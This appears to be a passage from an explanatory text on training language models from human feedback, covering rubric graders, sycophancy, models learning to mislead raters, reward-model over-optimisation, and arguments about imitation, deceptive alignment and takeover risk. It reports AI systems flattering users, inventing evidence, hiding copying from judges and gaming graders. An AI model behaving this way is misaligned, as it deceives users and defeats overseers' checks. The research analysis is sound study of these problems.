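Highlighting a wrong span of text is quicker than correcting it because the rater doesn't have to know the right answer. Training can give the highlighted word a multiplier of −1 and the rest 0, so the verb's probability no longer moves up and down at random with the day's. However, a rater can't highlight missing words. If the notice omits the room, the rater has to edit the text, write a comment or give the whole text a lower score. This is a serious limitation for summaries, where feedback improved coverage the most. Raters also have to grade severity to distinguish a wrong day from a spelling mistake.

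Rating each step suits mathematics, where rewarding only the final answer can reinforce a faulty step. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of written marking criteria, cites work that penalises such steps explicitly. Step ratings require raters who can follow the argument, and they often record only whether a step is correct. In that case, a slip that the writer fixes two lines later gets the same penalty as one that ruins the solution. To tell them apart, a developer needs an estimate of how each step changes the chance of success, which a critic or AggreVaTe's cost-to-go provides.

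### Reward, label or advantage

Researchers used human approval to train game-playing programs and robots well before they applied it to language models. A person watched the learner and pressed a button for "good" or "bad" after individual actions. Researchers disagreed about how the learner should interpret this feedback.

The simplest approach is to treat the trainer's signals of approval as rewards and have the learner maximise their total. This can go wrong if the trainer praises progress. For example, if a driver heading for the station hears "good" at each correct turn around the park, they can collect more praise by circling the park for ever than by arriving. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which cycles of positive reward like this led to unintended behaviour.

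Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoided the cycles with a method called TAMER, which trains a model, Ĥ(s,a), to predict the person's feedback on each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. Like a reward function, the model learns one fixed score for each action in each situation. But TAMER doesn't add up future approval, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered the long-term effects. They describe the feedback as "a direct label" on recent behaviour, not an exact replacement for the usual reward. If the trainer presses "bad" when the driver starts another lap, the driver leaves the park, even if further laps might bring a lot of praise.

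When a TAMER learner predicts scores accurately, only their order affects what it does. If braking at a red light scores 5, the learner brakes whether driving through scores 4 or −1,000. The sizes of the scores matter only when the model cannot predict them all well.

MacGlashan and colleagues argued that approval depends on the learner's recent behaviour. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The workers first learned that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, then watched it behave that way for two episodes. In the third episode, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50.

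| Earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same first step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Trainers praised the same step when it improved on bad behaviour and criticised it otherwise. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not significant, so the ratings did not follow the dog's earlier performance closely. The evidence that feedback can change sign is fairly good, though it comes from one step of one simple game. Knox and Stone had also suspected that trainers would raise their standards as a learner improved, and recommended a model that could keep adjusting, but had not tested the idea.

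An advantage changes sign in the same way. Suppose a third route to the station takes 12 minutes. For a driver who normally takes 16 minutes through town, its advantage is +4. Once the driver has learned to use the 10-minute bypass, the advantage of the third route is −2. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore put the feedback f directly into the policy gradient, in a method they named COACH:

change in θ = α f ∇ln π(a|s)

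where α sets the size of the update. If people's feedback equals the advantage, this is an ordinary policy gradient, and the learner needs no critic because the trainer acts as one. Praise cycles also disappear, because advantages average to zero under the current policy. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this property to prove that a variant of COACH converges when feedback is the advantage.

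The same praise has different effects under the two interpretations. Suppose a robot has received a burst of rapid praise for staying still near a ball, so TAMER's score for staying is 10, while its score for moving forward is 4. The trainer now gives one more "good" for staying, worth 1. TAMER treats this as a new measurement of the score and lowers its estimate towards 1. If the estimate falls below 4, the robot starts to move, although the trainer has only ever praised it for staying. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot. Under COACH, any praise for an action makes that action more probable.

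The researchers trained the robot in five behaviours. COACH learned all of them, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned the three simpler ones and tended to forget earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers and gave less praise as the robot improved, which suits COACH but disrupts TAMER's learning. The test shows that how a method interprets feedback matters, but not which method would work better with an ordinary user.

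COACH also does not guarantee that serious errors get large penalties. The person giving feedback has to express the size of the advantage, and many interfaces make that difficult. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a version for neural networks in which feedback can only be −1, 0 or 1, so it indicates the direction of the update but not how serious an error is.

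Comparing finished answers avoids part of the dispute. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. A rater whose standards have risen might mark both answers lower but should still prefer the same one. The reward model still resembles TAMER's, because it learns a fixed function from past judgements. Training relies on that function still holding for the answers the improved model writes.

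### Rubrics and AI graders

In more recent work, a language model often does the grading from a written list of criteria, known as a *rubric*. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. In one version, the grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

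Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

A rubric for the notice might list the right day as essential, the room as important and brevity as optional, with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. The weights total 2, so the wrong day lowers the reward by 0.5, a missing room by 0.35 and wordiness by 0.15. Whoever writes the rubric can set these ratios directly, whereas with comparisons they depend on how consistent the raters are. But on this scale an essential criterion counts only 3.3 times as much as an optional one, and its effect on the reward shrinks as the list grows. With five more essential criteria, the wrong day would lower the reward by only 0.14.

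Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, work on questions about images and combine the criteria so that essential ones take priority over additional ones. Where a fixed rule can check a criterion, a language model only extracts the relevant part of the answer, and the rule is used to check that part. An AI grader judges the remaining criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric rewards with plain supervised fine-tuning on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. They trained on about 3,500 prompts and held out 1,000 for testing. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO.

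| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward from an AI grader's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Reward from an AI grader's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubric training with reference answers scored 15.5 percentage points higher than supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with an unguided overall mark was only 3.5 points ahead, so most of the gain depended on giving the grader better information about what mattered. The test somewhat favours the rubric-trained models, because it also scores answers by rubric and rewards the kind of completeness they were trained for. In all three rubric rows, the grader read the criteria and then gave a single mark from 1 to 10. This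 version did better overall in the main tests than the fixed formula. Gunjal and colleagues describe the formula as sometimes brittle, but as giving more control over the penalty for each error.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports a larger gap for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering questions about technical documents. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rubric score from 26.1% to 41.8%, and GRPO raised it to roughly 71%. The same AI grader marked all the answers, using the same kind of rubric as in GRPO training, so this test is similarly biased.

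Detailed rubrics do not always improve scores much. In *ARES* (2026), average scores over seven benchmarks were 52.69 with a separate rubric for each question, 51.79 with one general rubric and 49.53 with an AI grader that had no rubric. Rewarding similarity to a reference answer gave the best HealthBench result but was unstable across the other benchmarks.

The grader's own preferences also affect training. *QUBRIC* (2026) compares three training runs that used the same rubrics but different AI graders. All three improved substantially on the supervised starting model and ended at similar quality, but one grader rewarded longer answers, and the model trained with it reached the length limit more often.

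Developers can also save money by training a small grader to imitate a large one. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests graders with 1.7 billion parameters, some fine-tuned on GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts, and measures them by agreement with GPT-4o. A small grader can do well on this test while repeating GPT-4o's mistakes, and a policy trained on its scores would learn from those mistakes too.

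## Errors that human raters do not penalise

Raters can mark an answer down only for errors they notice, and only as far as those errors bother them. Suppose one answer contains a false claim that does its reader 10 units of harm, and another contains a clumsy phrase that does 1 unit. Raters notice the false claim 5% of the time and the clumsy phrase 90% of the time, and they deduct one mark per unit of harm for each error they notice. The average deduction is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 marks for the false claim and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 marks for the clumsy phrase. Training on these marks therefore prioritises the clumsy phrase, although the false claim does ten times as much harm. The false claim would take priority only if raters noticed it more than 9% of the time.

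If a share q of answers contain a false claim, and raters notice it with probability n and deduct 10 points when they do, the average deduction per answer is 10qn. Halving either q or n raises the reward by the same amount, but only halving q helps the reader. If an invented statistic earns an answer 0.6 points by making it look better researched, and the average deduction for it is 0.5 points, training will make invented statistics more common.

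Behavioural cloning has no such incentive. It copies the demonstrators' own false claims, but does not favour the ones that are hardest to spot.

### How much raters mind a factual error

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much different errors affect people's overall judgements. The study used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A separate group gave the same texts an overall mark from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

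Refusals lowered the overall mark most. Factual errors and misstatements of the material in the user's request lowered it much less. Crowdworkers had found these errors when told to look for them. The errors they missed probably lowered the mark even less.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone by giving the models hidden instructions to write in various styles, including authoritatively or cautiously. They checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones.

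Assertiveness also correlated with overall marks, at 0.68. Raters may have rewarded the tone itself, or good answers may sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality mark. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways too.

### The copied picture

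Some errors would escape even a very capable judge. Christiano, who described the block-stacking problem, gives the example of a learner that is asked to draw a picture and copies an existing one with a few changes. The learner needs to look at only one picture to do this, but the judge has to check every existing picture to rule out copying. If there are a million pictures and the judge has time to compare 1,000, the judge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the original. A penalty of 10 for copying would then lower the learner's reward by only 0.01 on average.

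Christiano assumes that the judge is smarter than the learner, so the problem is not that the judge lacks skill. He argues that this kind of training works if the judge knows more than the learner about whether an action is good, because the learner's best estimate of the judge's mark is then also its best estimate of how good the action is. That condition fails here because the process that produced the picture contains information the judge does not have.

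He proposes to remedy this by showing the judge how the learner made the picture. This is straightforward if the learner looked up an existing picture while drawing, since the judge can see which one. It is much harder if the learner memorised the picture in training, because the only trace is in the network's weights. The learner could also be trained to explain its work, for instance by identifying which training images its drawing resembles.

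Christiano sees two difficulties with such explanations. The range of possible explanations is huge, and measuring how useful each one is is complicated. The learner's two goals also conflict, because a useful explanation will sometimes lower the mark for the picture. A learner that is trained only to raise that mark does better by not disclosing the copying.

Imitation can have the same problem. The evaluator in the "meeting halfway" procedure would find it just as hard to recognise a copied picture. It also cannot inspect the learner's computation, because that would reveal whose picture it was looking at.

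### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants sometimes changed it to a wrong one. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested an incorrect answer.

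"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examines whether human approval encourages sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It uses 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated the effect of each feature with the others held fixed. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of people's choices. But no feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

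Sharma and colleagues then ran a harder test with 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, so it was unusually persuasive. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

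Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such preferences make a model more sycophantic. The ideal policy for reward with a KL penalty is the starting policy reweighted by exp(r/β). If the starting model agrees with a false belief with probability p, training changes that probability by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time and β = 0.5. Agreement rises to 40% if every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting answer, and falls to 8% if every correcting answer scores 0.5 higher. A model that almost never agrees initially changes little either way, because p(1 − p) is close to zero.

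Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that were correct, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. When a program chose the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers, agreement increased on those questions and decreased on the others, as the formula predicts.

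Agreeing with a user is not always an error, since users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore graded whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it, using three datasets of human choices. The table shows the share of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

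| Dataset | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, crowdworkers chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, uses raters from five countries. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that sycophancy would be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, although the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them.

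Raters were not consistently more careful when more was at stake. Their preference for agreeable answers rose from 7.8% on low-stakes claims to 16.3% on high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF.

Newer models are still sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which users simply stated a wrong opinion. Models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inserting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. This effect arises during use, so better training data may not be enough to remove it.

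The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user can approve of an answer within seconds, but the harm from an impulsive decision may take weeks to appear, so immediate approval does not reflect all the harm. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training to steer the model away from this behaviour.

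### Convincing but wrong

A model trained on human approval can also learn to make its mistakes harder to detect, which lowers n in the earlier calculation. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In one, a model read a story, answered a two-choice question about it, and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People then had 3 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and 10 minutes for each program.

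For the reading task, one reward model learned from human judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. The table compares human judgements before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
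| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, the chance that raters caught a wrong answer fell from 59% to 35%. If raters deduct 10 points for each wrong answer they catch, the average deduction for a wrong answer falls from 5.9 to 3.5.

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but people found the invented evidence more convincing afterwards. The model also argued more consistently after RLHF. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot.

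The reading experiments had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the story, so they could not check whether an answer was correct. The program also cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model being trained did not have enough text to work out the answer, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

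They corrected these problems in the setting with the general reward model, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings.

This weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The original human results still show what can happen when the reward contains almost no information about correctness. Training made the arguments sound more convincing, which was what the reward models could assess, and the arguments misled people as well as the reward models.

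*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different test. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received a perfect satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to mislead).

### Optimising a reward model too far

A reward model's predictions can be wrong. In *over-optimisation*, the predicted score keeps rising while the score people would actually give falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*.

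Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model corrects it in 80% of its answers and agrees in the other 20%. Raters would score every correction 1 and every agreeing answer 0. The reward model predicts these scores correctly except for the 1% of agreeing answers that cite an invented study. Its training data contained few such answers, and it scores them 5. The table shows the ideal policy for different strengths of the KL penalty.

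| Penalty strength β | KL divergence from the starting model | Predicted mark | Mark from raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.37 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 4.51 | 0.12 |

With a strong penalty, the model mostly learns to correct users more often. With a weak penalty, the share of its answers that cite an invented study rises from 0.2% before training to 88% after. Reward-model mistakes that affect few answers at first can therefore come to affect most of them.

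The penalty limits this by discouraging large changes in probability. An answer that becomes k times as probable receives a penalty of β ln k. Going from 0.2% to 88% multiplies the probability by about 440, which gives a penalty of 3.0 at β = 0.5 and 12.2 at β = 2. The extra reward for the invented study outweighs the first penalty but not the second.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al.) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's answers varied, and it stops them from becoming too different from the ones the reward model was trained on. The reward model's predictions about answers outside that range have little evidence behind them.

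The penalty is much less effective against errors that the starting model already makes often. Doubling the probability of an ordinary answer that agrees with the user, from 20% to 40%, incurs a penalty of only 0.69β. If the reward model gives agreement higher scores, a penalty strong enough to prevent this increase would also limit many useful changes.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, which subtracts β ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief, when that quantity is positive. This is the smallest change to the ideal policy that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level. In the last row of the table, the deduction would be 1.7 and bring agreement back to 20%. But nearly all the answers that still agreed would cite an invented study, because the deduction is the same for every agreeing answer. The method also needs a reliable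 way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training could exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Tests and other automatic graders

When a program can check the result, developers can do without human approval. A *unit test* runs code on a chosen input and checks the output, so confident explanations and neat formatting don't affect the result. But a given test either always catches an error or never does, whereas a person might notice it some of the time. If the tests for a sorting program use only short lists, a program that fails on long lists always gets full marks.

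In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, from a full set that averaged 34. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, close to the 0.63 between two people's judgements. Passing the full set, the best available measure of correctness, had a correlation of only 0.49 with human judgements.

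After training, the model's incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a human evaluator wrote, although training had not used those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The model's attempt at the same problem before training passed 58.3%, but evaluators could find the fault because the code was easier to follow. Wen and colleagues also found that incorrect programs became more complex and had fewer separate functions after training, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests.

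Here too, the set-up may have exaggerated the effect. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

Shapira and colleagues regard bias in a reward of this kind as a specification failure, since a correct checker should tell good results from bad. The remedy is clearer than for human bias because a developer can add the missing tests, though the developer still has to think of the cases that the existing tests leave out.

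AI graders can assess qualities that no fixed test covers, but their written criteria can still miss some errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested this by selecting 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that sound desirable but seemed likely to make a grader favour agreement. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using criteria that either emphasised these values or played them down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the criteria that emphasised them. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

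The effect is modest and comes from one small model, with values picked to produce it. The result still shows that a developer can reward sycophancy without asking for it, because a grader may treat a necessary correction as a lack of empathy.

### Helping raters notice more

A little careful checking can change which errors training prioritises. In the opening example, suppose an expert examines one answer in ten and catches every false claim in it, while ordinary raters judge the rest. The chance of detecting a false claim rises from 5% to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5%. The average deduction for a false claim becomes 1.45, more than the 0.9 for a clumsy phrase.

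The developer could deduct 10/0.145 ≈ 69 whenever anyone finds a false claim, so that the average deduction equals the full harm of 10. With a larger deduction alone, the model could still raise its reward by hiding its mistakes. The expert's checks limit how much it could gain this way, because they keep the chance of detection at 10% or higher however well the model hides a false claim. Like any rare but heavy penalty, the larger deduction would make training noisier.

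Better instructions can also bring raters' judgements closer to what developers want. In a project before Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, raters gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the team gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly commented on their work. The raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This helps with errors that the researchers can see, but raters who learn to agree with the researchers will also miss the errors that the researchers miss.

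Instructions can also improve a reward model's scores. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored it. When they used the scores to choose the best of many answers, the chosen answers were less sycophantic with the request than without it. The reward model had therefore learned something about truthfulness that its usual scores did not fully reflect. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model without the request chose a sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge. Adding the request closed only part of this gap.

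Access to the evidence made a larger difference in the rerun by Chandna and colleagues. With the newer language model but the stories still missing or cut short, accuracy after training was little better than chance. It reached 72% when the full stories were provided. Both the model and its judge received the extra text, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from better judging.

More effort from raters does not always help. In a study by Wen and colleagues, raters checking programs could write and run their own tests, and they earned more for correct decisions. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, but made more mistakes. Wen and colleagues mention several kinds of AI assistance for raters, including written critiques, automatically generated tests and debates between models, but note that most studies of such assistance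 had not tried it on subtle, misleading errors.

All of these aids depend on evidence that someone can examine. An expert with plenty of time can check a quotation against a story or run a program on difficult inputs. But if the only evidence that a picture is a copy is in the learner's weights, more time and better instructions will not help the expert find it.

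## Safety arguments for copying people and for approving single actions

Training on human approval searches for behaviour that raters score highly, so it can strengthen errors they miss. AI safety researchers have proposed two main ways to limit that search. One is to train the system only to copy people. The other is to have a person judge each action on its merits and give the system no credit for the action's later consequences.

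### The case for copying

Christiano describes a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main advantage, as he puts it on Arbital, is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it will not plot to seize power unless the user would in its place, and this protection does not depend on anyone recognising a bad plan.

He thinks two practical problems can be solved. The first is that a user is not in the same position as the machine, but the user can operate it by remote control, which produces records in the right form. The second is that the user might do the task badly, in which case another AI can help. For example, that AI might handle a robot's basic movements while the user decides how to combine them, and the new system then copies what they do together.

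In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply the argument to human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people in that position would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced imitator to imitate well, so they conclude that it would probably not cause extinction.

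The first premise is weaker than it looks because nobody has ever had the means to take total control, so the records don't show what people would do if they had them. One reply is that a system trained to copy people gets roughly their skills, which have never been enough for that. This reply is somewhat weaker if those people work with powerful AI assistance.

### Two objections and their answers

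Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an imitator could still cause extinction. One, from Krueger (2019), is that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler description of behaviour than "achieve this goal as a person would". An imitator that learned the simpler description might pursue the goal by any means, including taking control of everything that could interfere.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to fit all the records, and even the most thorough person has never pursued a goal by first taking over the world. A rule that predicts human behaviour in most situations and perfect optimisation in a few is also more complicated than one that predicts human behaviour everywhere.

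Log-loss supports this reply wherever the records distinguish the two descriptions. If one description typically gives the recorded action a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.25, the log-loss gap is 0.69 per record, or 693 over 1,000 records. That would outweigh a large difference in simplicity. The reply is convincing for plans as extreme as world takeover, but it does less to rule out smaller departures, such as pursuing a sales target more single-mindedly than any employee would.

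Hubinger and colleagues (2019) raised a different possibility, known as *deceptive alignment*. A network might develop a part with its own goals. That part would copy people during training to avoid being changed, then act differently once the system was in use.

Cohen and Hutter give two answers. First, training favours only accurate prediction, so it creates no pressure for such a part to represent itself as something that will still exist after the next update. Second, the part could not protect itself. Its only useful job during training would be to pass on the output of another part that predicts people, which a fixed connection could do just as well, so training should repurpose the scheming part for something more useful.

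The first answer looks weaker for language models, because their training text includes many accounts of how developers train and use such models. The second depends on training continuing to change the idle part. Log-loss changes a parameter only if that parameter affects the predictions, so it does not change a part that has no effect during training. Such a part would disappear only if a penalty on large parameters shrank it or the network reused its parameters for other functions. Cohen and Hutter expect something like the latter, but admit that the argument is not decisive. They also point out that Hubinger and colleagues' examples concern systems trained by reinforcement learning, which makes them weak evidence about pure imitators.

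### Rare actions that no person would take

The case for copying assumes a good imitator. A low log-loss does limit how often an imitator can act in ways no person would. Let B be the set of actions that no person would take in some situation. The person stays outside B with probability 1 and the learner with probability 1 − π(B), so

KL(person‖learner) ≥ −ln(1 − π(B))

When the divergence is small, π(B) is therefore at most about as large as the divergence. At a divergence of 0.000001 per decision, the system would take at most one such action in a million decisions. But a system that makes a billion decisions a day could take 1,000 of these actions every day, and log-loss does not measure how much harm each one does.

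Tests could hardly confirm a divergence that small, because the measured log-loss varies with the person's chance choices. For a driver who turns left nine times in ten, averaging out that variation to within 0.000001 would take roughly 400 billion recorded turns. The limit also covers only the situations that people visit. For a learner that cannot match the person at all, like the slow block-stacking robot, the divergence is too large for the limit to be useful.

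A scheme to take over the world would need many such actions in a row. If ten errors are independent and each has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance that all ten happen is 1 in 10⁶⁰. The case for copying is therefore much stronger against long schemes than against single harmful acts.

In practice, the errors may not be independent, because one sentence that no person would write can make another such sentence more likely. Cohen and Hutter discuss a similar case where a model continues a story about a machine that takes over the world. They argue that a human author could not write a plan that would really work, so a copy of the author could not either. In that case, the imitator's limited skill protects people more than its accuracy does.

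### Quantilisers

Copying people also limits a system to roughly human performance. A *quantiliser* is meant to do somewhat better while keeping a guarantee. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

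A quantiliser starts from the probability γ(a) that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a share q of the person's probability, and chooses among them at random in the person's proportions. No action can become more than 1/q times as probable as it was for the person. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

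Σₐ π_q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ γ(a) c(a)

where π_q is the quantiliser's policy. The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of copying the person. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or which actions cause it.

If one in a million human trading strategies would crash the market, at a cost of 10 million, the expected cost of copying a random trader is 10. Picking at random from the top 1% of strategies (q = 0.01) has an expected cost of at most 1,000, even if every strategy that causes a crash ranks at the very top. A system that always picked the top-ranked strategy could cause a crash every time, at a cost of 10 million.

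The method also helps when a reward model is over-optimised. In the previous section's example, 0.2% of the starting model's answers cited an invented study, and the reward model wrongly scored them highest. The best KL penalty in the table raised the raters' average mark from 0.80 to 0.86. With q = 0.1, a quantiliser would cite invented studies in 2% of its answers and give corrections in the other 98%, for an average mark of 0.98. With q = 0.01, it would cite invented studies in 20% of its answers, and the average mark would fall back to 0.80. A good value of q therefore depends on how common the harmful answers are, which the developer may not know.

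Sampling n answers and choosing the best has a similar limit. A harmful answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so the probability of choosing one is at most n times the probability that a single sample is harmful. This limit is not very reassuring when n is 4,096, because it allows harmful answers to become up to 4,096 times as likely.

The guarantee also weakens quickly if a system quantilises each decision separately. Over ten decisions with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence could become up to 10¹⁰ times as probable as it would be if a person were acting. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but the system needs to know how likely a person is to choose each one. A quantiliser still gives zero probability to actions that people never take, so it would not stack the blocks slowly either.

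### Staying close to a learned copy

Nobody knows a person's true probabilities, so a developer has to use an imitator's estimates. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study this problem for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and show that the penalty is not a reliable safeguard when its reference policy is a *Bayesian* predictor, which weighs many possible explanations of the person's behaviour.

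The penalty can fail because the predictor may give some probability to actions the person would never take. If a person has faced the same situation 9,998 times without taking a certain harmful action, Laplace's rule, a standard rule for estimating rare events, gives the action a probability of 1/(9,998 + 2), or 0.0001. If the person would never take it, a penalty based on their real policy would be infinite. The penalty based on the estimate is only β ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2β, even if the learner takes the action every time, so a large enough reward would outweigh it.

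Cohen and colleagues propose a different principle, "don't do anything I mightn't do", under which the imitator asks for help when it is uncertain. This gives a formal guarantee, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run, so any practical system would have to approximate it. A person must also be available to answer the imitator's requests.

### Rating actions instead of copying them

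Christiano proposed a different kind of system in 2014, the *approval-directed agent*. It estimates how highly a person, the *overseer*, would rate each available action after thinking about it at length. It then takes the action with the highest estimated rating.

The table compares three ways of choosing an action for the block-stacking robot. A camera counts the blocks in the pile, and the robot can hold up a photograph of a ten-block tower.

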